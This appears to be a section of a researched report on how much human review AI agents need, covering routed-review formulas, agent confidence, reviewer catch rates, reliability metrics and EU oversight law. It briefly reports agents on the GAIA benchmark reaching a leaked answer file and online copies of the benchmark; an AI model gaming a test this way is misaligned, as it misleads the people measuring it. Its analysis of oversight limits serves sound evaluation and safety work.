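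Skill loss can also distort the comparison between the team and the person alone. Suppose pharmacists catch 80% of harmful orders before the agent is introduced and 85% when they first use it. A year later, they catch 70% unaided and 82% with the agent. The agent's apparent benefit has grown from 5 points to 12, although patients are less safe than when the pharmacists first used it. The hospital would notice this decline only if it had kept the original figures or had a comparison group.

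There is little evidence on whether this happens with agents in hospitals. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of research in a neighbouring profession, found 13 reports that met its criteria, only two of which had evaluated nurses and AI working together in live care. Regular shifts without the agent would give a hospital some of the missing data. But they would also give pharmacists practice, so the skills the hospital measured might hold up better than those of pharmacists who used the agent every day.

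## Deciding how much human review an agent needs

The hospital's pharmacists check every change the medication agent makes. A hospital with too few pharmacists to do this might prefer routed review. It then has to decide how many changes a pharmacist should still check, and which ones.

READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), from the AI data company Scale AI, is a method for calculating how much human review an agent needs. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an oversight policy as a rule for when the agent may work alone and when a person intervenes. The organisation sets the reliability it needs, and testers look for the cheapest policy that achieves it.

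### The formula for routed review

In the simplest policy, the agent finishes a case and states how confident it is. The organisation accepts the answer if the confidence reaches a cutoff and otherwise sends it to a reviewer. A case can end well because the organisation accepted a right answer, or because a reviewer got it right. Adding the two probabilities gives the joint reliability:

*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

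Here *c* is the share of cases accepted without human review, *a* is the agent's accuracy on those cases, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that end up right.

Suppose an agent is right on 73% of 1,000 cases. The cutoff lets 700 through (*c* = 0.7), and the agent is right on 78% of those (*a* = 0.78).

| | Cases | Agent alone right | Right if reviewers succeed on 90% | Right if reviewers succeed on 60% |
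|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted unseen | 700 | 546 | 546 | 546 |
| Sent to a reviewer | 300 | 184 | 270 | 180 |
| Total | 1,000 | 730 | 816 | 726 |

Good reviewers raise reliability from 73% to 81.6%. If reviewers succeed on only 60% of routed cases, reliability is 72.6%, slightly below the agent's 73% alone, and the organisation has still paid for 300 reviews. Review helps only when *h* exceeds 61.3%, the agent's own accuracy on the 300 routed cases, because reviewers below that level change more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

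In experiments, people reviewing agents have caught between 14% and 60% of mistakes. If reviewers left every right answer alone and repaired 60% of the wrong ones, *h* would be about 85% and reliability 80%. If they repaired 14%, *h* would be 67% and reliability under 75%.

The more accurate an agent is, the more accurate its reviewers must be for review to help. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) simulated a system that was right 92.7% of the time without review. A routing policy designed for perfect reviewers lowered accuracy to 91.3% when the reviewers were right 90% of the time, and raised it to 93.6% when they were right 95% of the time.

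The method comes from selective prediction, in which a model withholds the answers it is least sure of. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces selective prediction to a 1970 rule by Chow for weighing the harm of an error against the harm of not answering. Selective prediction measures errors among the answers the model gives, but not what happens to the other cases. Learning to defer, which dates from 2018, also takes the person into account. Ideally, a case goes to a person when the person is more likely to get it right, which is not always when the model is unsure, since some cases are hard for both. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives a training objective whose best solution is also the best division of cases between model and expert. READY adds a reliability target, a cost and a test on unused cases.

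### Choosing a policy and testing it

Chatrath and colleagues tried READY on clinical audits, which are checks of past patient records. They took the cases from *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from the records of real hospital patients. Its 750 cases cover 25 kinds of question, with 30 patients for each. One question is whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the record and the relevant guidelines, then answers "yes", "no", "not enough data" or "medically ambiguous" and states its confidence as a percentage.

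The researchers ran 16 systems once on every case and saved the results. Each agent finished before anyone decided whether to review its answer, so the researchers could try any cutoff on the saved runs. They randomly split the cases into two halves of 375 and used one half to find the cutoff that met the target with the least review. That policy is also the cheapest if every review costs the same.

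A cutoff chosen because it does well on one set of cases will usually do a little worse on another, so a policy had to reach 81% on the first half to qualify for a target of 76%. Across a range of targets, 95% of policies chosen with this margin passed the final test, compared with 46% of those chosen without it.

The researchers then froze the cutoff and applied it to the other 375 cases. With Claude Sonnet 5, the policy accepted 264 answers, of which 221 (83.7%) were right, and sent 111 to review. Assuming that reviewers would get 90% of those right, the estimated reliability was 85.6%. But 264 cases are only a sample, so the researchers replaced 83.7% with the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, which was 79.5%:

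0.704 × 0.795 + 0.296 × 0.90 = 82.6%

This is above 76%, so the policy qualified. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 failed the same test. Its policy sent only 10.9% of cases to review and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but the lower bound was 72.5%. The researchers can't adjust the cutoff and try again on the same 375 cases, because they would then be testing the cutoff on cases they had used to choose it.

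### Two agents with nearly the same accuracy

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate on the first half of the cases, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to qualify at the 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%.

The difference lies in how well each agent's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. On the half of the cases it was most confident about, Sonnet 5 was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 79.2% for GPT-5.4. Researchers often summarise this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (ties count as half). The AUROC was 0.68 for Sonnet 5 and 0.60 for GPT-5.4, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

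If cases had been chosen for review at random, people would have had to review nearly half of them for either agent to reach 81% on the first half. Using the agent's confidence to choose cases reduced the share needing review by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and about 19 for Sonnet 5. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to the AUROC (correlation −0.12), so ranking agents by accuracy does little to identify those whose confidence is lower when they are wrong.

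This can make an agent that costs more to run cheaper overall. An audit cost $0.92 with Sonnet 5 and $0.73 with GPT-5.4. If a clinician's review cost $20, the average cost per case would be $6.84 with Sonnet 5 and $8.57 with GPT-5.4. Sonnet 5 is cheaper when a review costs more than about $2.

In *Introducing READY*, Scale AI's summary of the work, Xue, Chatrath and Zhu overstate the finding. They write that agents with identical scores "can have opposite deployment verdicts", but both of these agents qualified. The agents' accuracy was also close only on the first half of the 750 cases. Over all the cases, Sonnet 5 was right 73.9% of the time and GPT-5.4 71.1%, which implies about 75% and 69% on the second half, used for the final test. The researchers chose both cutoffs using the first half, so the gap in the second half doesn't explain why GPT-5.4 needed more review, but it did help Sonnet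 5 in the final test.

The amount of review an agent needs to meet a single reliability target can also be misleading. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were both 66.4% accurate on the first half, and Qwen's confidence was better at picking out errors. But Qwen needed review on 61.9% of cases and MiniMax on only 33.9%. An agent can only use cutoffs that fall between the confidence levels it states, and Qwen's nearest usable cutoff gave much more reliability than the target required. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five different levels, and none of the cutoffs between them met the target. It could meet the target only by sending every case to a person, which amounts to not using its answers at all.

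The amount of review an agent needs also depends on how a right answer is defined. In a second analysis, the researchers counted an audit as successful only if the agent also avoided prohibited shortcuts, such as inferring a diagnosis from an administrative code alone. Under this definition, Sonnet 5 needed 41.6% review and GPT-5.4 needed 46.9%, which cut the gap between them almost in half.

### When confidence is a poor guide

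An organisation can use an agent's stated confidence to decide which cases a human reviews, even if that confidence doesn't match the agent's success rate. If the agent overstated its confidence by 20 points on every case, the organisation could raise the cutoff for skipping review by 20 points. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' confidence consistently exceeded their success rate but was still useful for ranking cases.

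In some kinds of work, even the ranking is poor. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked each model to judge whether its finished code was correct. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 22% of the tasks but on average estimated a 77% chance that its code was correct. The AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58 for all three, so routing by confidence would have been little better than routing at random. Telling the models to look for bugs first raised the AUROC to 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 but didn't help GPT-5.2-Codex. Newer models may do better, and 100 tasks leave wide margins of error. Still, a company shouldn't assume that routing by confidence will work for its coding agent just because it worked for a clinical one.

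Agents can also be confidently wrong about the same case. One audit concerned a patient with liver disease whose doctors had never tested the fluid in the patient's abdomen. The record couldn't show whether the fluid was infected, so the right answer was "not enough data". Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite answer, each with at least 78% confidence. A 75% confidence cutoff would have accepted all 13 answers, and asking a second agent would probably not have helped.

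Other signals can supplement or replace an agent's own confidence. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) uses probabilities from a different model to rank an agent's work. On 149 runs of τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, accepting only the better-ranked half raised accuracy from 77.2% to 86.7%. On 2,388 tool calls, the same method raised accuracy only from 69.2% to 74.3%.

The type of answer an agent gives can also help decide which cases need human review. Chatrath and colleagues tried sending every "not enough data" and "medically ambiguous" verdict to a person and using the confidence cutoff only for "yes" and "no". This needed slightly less review on average (48.9% of cases, compared with 53.0% using the cutoff alone), although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time. The uncertain verdicts were right only 49% of the time, compared with 76% for the definite ones.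 Simple rules like this are worth testing before an organisation relies on confidence alone.

### How good the reviewers have to be

The 90% success rate for reviewers was an assumption. No clinician reviewed the cases that the policies would have sent to them. Chatrath and colleagues say this openly and repeat the analysis with other values:

| Assumed success rate of reviewers | Review needed with Sonnet 5 | Review needed with GPT-5.4 |
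|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% |
| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% |

The gap of about 10 points between the two agents therefore depends partly on how accurate we assume the reviewers are. It almost disappears if reviewers are perfect, and grows to 27 points if they are right 80% of the time.

The assumption also limited reliability in the study to 90%, because no agent was more than 90% accurate on the cases it would have handled alone. To reach 85% reliability, every system needed people to review more than 90% of cases. A more accurate agent could exceed the 90% limit. If it were 97% accurate on the half of the cases it was surest of, and reviewers got 90% of the rest right, overall reliability would be 93.5%.

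READY's break-even figure is the lowest reviewer success rate at which a frozen policy would still qualify. For Sonnet 5, it is the value of *h* that brings the lower bound down to exactly 76%:

0.704 × 0.795 + 0.296 × *h* = 0.76

The answer is 67.7%. For GPT-5.4 it is 80.5%, so its policy depends on much better reviewers. (These figures differ from the 61.3% in the earlier example, which is the point where review starts to beat the agent alone.) An organisation can measure its own reviewers and compare them with the figure. If it measures them on few cases, it should use the lower end of the confidence interval for *h* as well.

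The closest thing to a measurement comes from a check of the benchmark's answer key, which three AI systems had produced by voting on each case. Clinicians judged a sample of the cases using the systems' reports, and Chatrath and colleagues found that the clinicians agreed with the key on 64 of 70 (91%). They agreed on all 46 cases where the systems were unanimous, but on only 18 of the 24 (75%) where one system disagreed. Routed cases are probably more like the disputed ones. At 75% agreement, Sonnet 5's policy would still qualify, but GPT-5.4's would not.

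Twenty-four cases are too few to settle the matter, and the clinicians compared three reports, which is a different task from reviewing one agent's answer. The answer key is also questionable because two of the three systems that voted on it were among the 16 being tested, and two clinicians judging the same case agreed only 80% of the time.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, had 259 clinicians decide how to treat hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. On the decisions where the AI would have withheld its prediction, clinicians working without AI were right 62% of the time. The experimenters had used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction and only a few right ones, so these decisions may have been harder than those a real agent would pass on. Even so, a hospital that assumed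 its clinicians would get 90% of the passed-on decisions right could be greatly overestimating their accuracy.

Clinicians also behaved differently when they knew that the AI had declined to answer. Seeing its wrong predictions had lowered their accuracy from 62% to 50%. Showing a message that the model "defers to you" instead restored some of that accuracy, but these clinicians failed to give needed treatment to more patients than clinicians without AI did. Small changes in presentation can also affect accuracy. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), people were right 60.4% of the time when told that the AI had deferred and 57.4% when not told.

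The cutoff can affect how accurate reviewers are, because it determines which cases they see. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that three common deferral methods disproportionately sent people the kind of case that had been rare in training. They then had 226 people classify 150 images of galaxies. Those who saw mostly one type were less accurate on that type than those who saw a balanced mix, perhaps because they doubted that so many answers in a row could be the same. A hospital that moves its cutoff should therefore measure *h* again.

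Once the system is in use, comparing cases just above and just below the cutoff can show whether review helps. These cases should be very similar, except that a person reviews only those below. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) uses this comparison to estimate the effect of handing a case to a person. The estimate applies only near the cutoff, so it doesn't measure how well reviewers do on the cases that are hardest for the agent.

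### When a person steps in midway

Saved runs are enough to compare cutoffs because the agent has already finished its work, but they aren't enough when a person approves individual steps, answers the agent's questions or takes over halfway. Suppose that in a saved run, an agent auditing a kidney injury picks the wrong CT scan at its fifth step. The run shows only what the agent did next without a correction. If a clinician had corrected it, the agent might have finished the audit properly, made a new mistake or asked the clinician ten more questions.

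Testers therefore have to run the agent again under each policy they want to compare, with real or simulated people taking part. They also have to count any work an intervention adds to the agent's run, as well as the clinician's time. READY's definitions of reliability and cost cover this situation, but Chatrath and colleagues leave large-scale tests of it to future work. The lack of such tests is a serious gap for agents that send money or delete files, because a review at the end may come after the damage.

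Confidence may be less useful for deciding when to interrupt an agent. Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates of success when the coding agents were a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through. Confidence usually fell as the work went on, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. Interrupting the agent to get help whenever confidence dropped would therefore have stopped many successful runs. For an agent whose steps can do lasting damage, it seems safer to require approval for particular actions, such as deleting a database, however confident the agent is.

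### Limiting the errors that nobody sees

In the example with 1,000 cases and good reviewers, 184 final answers are wrong. The organisation accepted 154 of these without review, and the reviewers got the other 30 wrong, so even perfect reviewers would leave 154 wrong answers.

The formula for *R* also gives a fatal dose the same weight as a misdated note. A confidence cutoff doesn't correct for this, because it doesn't depend on the consequences of an error. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) similarly argues that the likelihood of an error isn't enough to set review priorities, because the benefit of a review also depends on how much harm the error would do and whether the reviewer could fix it.

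Errors that no human reviews therefore need their own limit. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026), the user declares in advance how often the system may act wrongly without review. READY has an optional limit on severity, which can be a maximum probability of a specified severe error or a maximum average loss in, say, the worst 1% of cases. The clinical-audit results use only the reliability target, so a policy could qualify in that study even if some of its unreviewed errors were dangerous.

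Checking a severity limit takes far more evidence than estimating an average. The worst 1% of 375 cases is about four. If none of the 264 answers accepted from Sonnet 5 had contained a severe error, the true rate could still have been as high as 1.1%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate was below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 accepted answers with no severe errors.

A hospital can guard against dangers it already knows about without waiting for that evidence. It can send every change to an opioid or a blood thinner to a pharmacist, however confident the agent is. Randomly rechecking changes that were accepted without review can then reveal dangers nobody anticipated.

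## What team testing costs and where standard benchmarks remain necessary

The hospital needs about 74 pharmacists, each reviewing 10 faulty changes, to estimate its catch rate to within 5 percentage points. If one change in 20 is faulty, each pharmacist reviews 200 changes, or 14,800 in total. At two minutes per change and $75 an hour (both invented figures), their time costs $37,000, and the arm without the agent costs extra. Chatrath and colleagues' clinical audits cost $0.92 each with Claude Sonnet 5, so running that agent once on all 750 cases costs about $690.

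### Speed, repetition and comparison

Agent-only tests are also faster and easier to repeat. Rabanser and colleagues publish current results for 15 agents in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Four readers told them that an early version of their consistency formula was wrong. It gave zero to any task on which repeated runs disagreed, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored the same as one that succeeded three times. The corrected formula gives them 0.36 and 0.04, respectively. The researchers also found that agents tested on the GAIA benchmark had access to a file containing the answers, and that in many cases the agents had gone straight to online copies of the benchmark.

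Both problems were fixable. Testers can correct a formula using only the saved results, and they can restart an agent so that it doesn't remember a leaked answer. If a pharmacist had seen the answer, the hospital would have to find new cases or new pharmacists.

Team tests are worst at comparing many agents. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70% takes about 290 seeded errors for each version of an agent. Comparing 15 agents with the same sensitivity would take 4,350 errors, or about 218 pharmacists reviewing 20 each, even ignoring the differences between pharmacists.

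Agent-only rankings are less precise than they look. The cleaned version of τ-bench has 26 tasks, so a single task changes an agent's accuracy by nearly 4 percentage points, more than the gap between some leading models. Published costs can mislead too. Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard that shows what each agent cost to run, lists one agent that scored 38.8% on a web assistance test for about $15 and another that scored 35.2% for about $41. Neither cost includes the time a person spends checking the answers.

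All these results go out of date. HAL's maintainers have paused adding new models while they work on reliability. In late November 2026, the newest models on the reliability tracker were from the middle of the year, and it had no results for Claude Opus 4.8. If specialists can't keep up with new models even when their tests involve no participants, a hospital has little chance of running a full trial for each update. It can at least reuse the arm in which pharmacists worked without the agent, because a new model doesn't change those results. They go out of date more slowly, as the staff and their skills change.

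### The argument for testing people and AI together

Kulveit and colleagues think team tests are worth the expense, mainly for economic reasons. Researchers usually call a task solved when an AI working alone beats a person working alone. Developers then improve what the benchmarks measure, so they build systems that replace people. Economists distinguish these systems from technologies that make workers more productive, which tend to create new tasks and can raise wages and employment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that developers would build more of these productivity-raising technologies if benchmarks rewarded good teamwork.

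They add that tests of the AI alone don't measure abilities that a colleague needs, such as asking a clarifying question, admitting doubt or helping the other person learn. Some risks appear only when people are involved. A test of whether an AI could help someone design a bioweapon is already a test of a human-AI team, and testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the danger.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that solo benchmarks lead companies to replace people. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that economic models seldom examine how benchmarks and leaderboards steer research. A company that can save wages by replacing staff also has a reason to do so whatever the benchmarks measure. Kulveit and colleagues cite Anthropic figures in which the share of tasks classified as augmenting people rose from 47% in 2025 to 52%, while solo benchmarks still dominated. One company's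 automatic classification is weak evidence, but the figures don't suggest that solo benchmarks have been displacing people.

They also rely too heavily on a study by Bansal and colleagues, which they say shows that the most accurate AI can make a worse team because people struggle to predict complex models. That study used simulated users, so it can't show what people struggle with. The safety argument for team tests doesn't depend on either point.

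Kulveit and colleagues answer six objections, including one about cost. They reply that researchers could share testing platforms, recruit participants through companies like those used for clinical trials, and use simulated people in early rounds. They cite LMArena, a leaderboard built on public votes, as proof that human judgments can be collected at scale. But picking the better of two answers takes a minute and no training, whereas reviewing medication orders for a whole shift requires a pharmacist. Shared platforms will therefore probably cut the cost of software and recruitment much more than the cost of expert time.

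Another objection is that people vary too much for results to be repeatable. Psychologists have long dealt with this by using larger samples and having the same people work under several conditions. Kulveit and colleagues single out skill at working with AI as something to measure first, since a group of experienced users could make a mediocre system look good.

One objection is that team testing isn't real AI research. The reply is that building a cooperative AI raises hard technical problems. Another objection is that the field of human-computer interaction already does this work. The reply is that the field's existing methods rely on surveys and trained observers, which don't scale to a leaderboard with hundreds of remote and often anonymous entries.

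The last two are that good collaboration is subjective and that it takes too many forms for one framework. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the team's results, the effects on the person (such as learning and mental effort) and how smoothly the two work together, with weights that depend on the work. For a person supervising an AI, they would prioritize the share of errors the person catches and whether the person stays attentive. That seems right, and it is a reason to keep satisfaction out of a safety score. In the experiment with the checklist of an agent's assumptions, reviewers became more confident without catching more errors.

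They don't want to abandon standalone tests, and propose three tiers:

| Tier | Purpose | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | Fast, cheap screening for basic ability | Run every new version on a fixed set of cases |
| Substitutes for team tests | Quick trials of ways to work together | Use simulated pharmacists to compare approval screens |
| Real participants | Systems close to deployment, or a baseline in a new field | Have pharmacists review the agent's changes under normal conditions |

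This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, provided the first tier doesn't require a minimum accuracy score. Such a requirement would reject an AI that scores modestly but finds what people miss, before it could reach the third tier. If an AI will check a person's work, testers should screen it by looking at which cases it gets right, which they can compare with the cases people get wrong before recruiting anyone.

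Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with software, using real problems reported in open-source projects. Software results are fairly objective, the tools record what everyone does, and many developers are available to recruit. Their paper is a proposal and reports no results from such a test.

### Twelve measures of an agent working alone

Rabanser and colleagues keep the person out of the test but replace the single score with twelve measures:

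| | Measure | What testers calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Types of action | How similar the mix of actions is between runs |
| | Order of actions | How similar the sequence is between runs |
| | Resources | How much cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail ÷ normal accuracy |
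| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool names change ÷ normal accuracy |
| | Wording | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², where success is 1 and failure 0 |
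| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are when it does break one |

Overall reliability is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. To measure these, the researchers made a fifth of tool calls fail at random, worded each task five different ways, and asked the agent to rate its confidence after finishing. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan report that an early version of the work took 500 benchmark runs for 14 models on two benchmarks. That is about 18 runs per model on each benchmark, so the method takes many times more runs than producing a single score, but it needs no participants.

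The measures reveal weaknesses that accuracy scores don't show. Averaged over both benchmarks, 12 of the 15 agents in the tracker kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed, but only two did so when the researchers reworded the instructions. Agents also tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task.

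Results for three recent models come from two of the tracker's subpages, Princeton University's *Provider* for the Gemini models and Princeton University's *Agent* for GPT-5.5:

| Model | GAIA accuracy | GAIA reliability | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.79 | 79.5% | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.82 | 82.1% | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 80.8% | 0.86 |

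GPT-5.5 is the most reliable of the three on τ-bench and the least reliable on GAIA, so an organisation can't assume that an agent that is reliable on one benchmark will be reliable on other work. Its outcome consistency on GAIA was 0.60. A task on which the five runs disagree scores either 0.36 or 0.04, so an average of 0.60 means that GPT-5.5 succeeded in some runs and failed in others on roughly 42% to 63% of the tasks.

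An agent can have a high reliability score and still get most tasks wrong. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists an agent that was right only 25.7% of the time but had a reliability of 0.82, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers designed the score to measure how an agent fails separately from how often it fails. An organisation therefore has to look at both accuracy and reliability.

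The safety score needs even more care because it combines how often an agent breaks rules with how severe the violations are. It multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity, which runs from 0.25 for mild violations to 1 for severe ones, and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that commits a mild violation in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, as does one that commits a severe violation in 1% of them. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall average because averaging can hide rare disasters, but their safety score can partly hide them too. The rate of severe violations is more useful for deciding whether to deploy an agent. An AI judge identified the violations, and its errors could matter a lot when severe violations are rare.

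### Where the agent has to be safe by itself

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that tools whose output a person reviews get a reliability "discount". The formula for a person who checks an AI gives the size of that discount:

highest acceptable rate of dangerous actions = tolerated harm rate ÷ (1 − catch rate)

Suppose an organisation will tolerate one harmful action in 100,000.

| Catch rate | Dangerous actions the agent may attempt |
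|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 14% | 1 in 86,000 |
| 60% | 1 in 40,000 |
| 95% | 1 in 5,000 |

At the 14% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, the agent has to be almost as safe as it would need to be with no reviewer. Even with an excellent reviewer, it has to meet a minimum standard. Confirming that it does requires a very large test. Showing that its rate of dangerous actions is below 1 in 5,000 takes about 15,000 actions without a dangerous one, and showing that it is below 1 in 86,000 takes about 260,000. An agent can produce that many in a simulated workplace, but hiring people to review them all would be far too expensive. Agent-only tests are therefore more informative about rare disasters, as long as the simulation includes the situations that cause them.

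The catch rate is zero when nobody can react in time. A car at 100 km/h covers about 83 metres in the three seconds a distracted driver might need to take over. Kulveit and colleagues accept that self-driving cars need thorough standalone tests, even though people share the road and monitor the fleets. An agent that sends irreversible payments needs them too. A hard limit can sometimes replace part of the standalone standard. If the shop's software blocks any refund above $100, the agent can't lose $10,000 on one request, however badly it misjudges the customer.

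Reviewers can also have too much to check. If an agent writes 50,000 lines of code overnight and a programmer can read 400 lines an hour, a full review takes 125 hours. In practice the programmer will read a small part and catch no errors in the rest. Sometimes the reviewer has the time but not the knowledge, or can't see how the agent reached its answer. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Automatic checks help with some work, such as proofs that a computer can verify. For the rest, testers can give the agent equally hard tasks with known answers. An organisation that can't do this has little basis for relying on the agent.

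Rabanser and colleagues think that high-stakes autonomous work needs an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable failures stop mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. The range is their judgment and isn't derived from an accident rate. At the pace of the discharge orders in the earlier example, the hospital's agent would make about 310,000 changes a year. That would mean about 310 errors a year at 99.9% accuracy and about three at 99.999%. The hospital would do better to count only the dangerous errors, as in its own test.

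The paper also acknowledges that its forecast could be wrong, since agents would reach 100% reliability within about three years if reliability kept rising in a straight line. It predicts much slower progress because it assumes each tenfold reduction in failures will be as hard as the one before. A few years of results on two benchmarks can't settle which forecast is right, but an organisation doesn't need to know, because it can test the agent it has.

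### When the agent and the overseer both fail

A company could use the discount to excuse selling an agent that makes many dangerous mistakes, by saying that customers are supposed to check its work. To prevent this, the discount should be based only on a catch rate measured with that version of the agent, reviewers like the customer's own, and faults about as rare as they will be in use. A developer with no such measurement should have to meet the standard for an unsupervised agent.

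The catch rate also depends on the developer and the employer. The developer decides whether a prompt explains what a command will do and whether the action waits for approval. The employer decides how many cases a person reviews in an hour. If nine in ten pharmacists miss a certain kind of fault in a realistic test, a pharmacist who misses it on the ward has performed normally. Blaming that pharmacist wouldn't make the next patient safer, but a clearer screen or a lighter workload might. Individual blame makes more sense when most reviewers with the same information and time would have caught the mistake.

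Courts have begun to deal with the simpler cases. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2024 decision in which a British Columbia tribunal confirmed that companies remain liable for information their chatbots give. The decision protects the customer, but it doesn't settle how a company should share the loss with the model's developer or with an employee who approved the answer.

The harm from strict thresholds is less visible, because nobody reports the accidents that a rejected aid would have prevented. In the laboratory example, a 75% threshold would have excluded the AI that reduced missed hazards from 200 to 30. Even half that benefit would be a lot to lose. Radpour's complaint about LabSafety Bench is strongest on this point.

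An aid still has to pass some test, since the nurses in the Ohio State experiment did worse with misleading predictions than with none. People should do at least as well with the aid as without it, including on the cases it gets wrong, and at a false alarm rate they can accept. An agent that acts needs to meet its own limit on dangerous actions before it is worth paying people to test how many of the remaining dangerous actions they catch.

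### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also says that overseers should be enabled to stay aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people remotely from their biometric data, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

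Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, or require anyone to measure how many they catch. A provider could supply a stop button, a clear manual and a warning about automation bias, and still not know whether overseers catch 14% of errors or 60%. Awareness is also a weak safeguard. Developers who knew of security problems with agents reviewed the agents' actions no more closely than other developers did.

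These duties don't apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also says the Act will take full effect in 2028. A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

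Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only delay its requirements. Requiring every provider to run a trial with dozens of professionals would add to the burden. A lighter rule could require a measured catch rate only from providers who rely on human review to justify an agent's error rate. The delay gives regulators and standards bodies time to work out how to measure catch rates.

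US regulators have gone further towards testing people and AI together, at least for medical devices. In 2021 the Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten non-binding principles for machine learning in these devices. Under one of them, developers should focus on the performance of the human-AI team, not just the model in isolation. The agency also has guidance, updated in 2022, for software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. The guidance describes tests of the software alone and studies that compare how well readers do with and without it.

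That combination is close to what a medication agent would need, but software that only marks images can't change a patient's record while the reader is looking.
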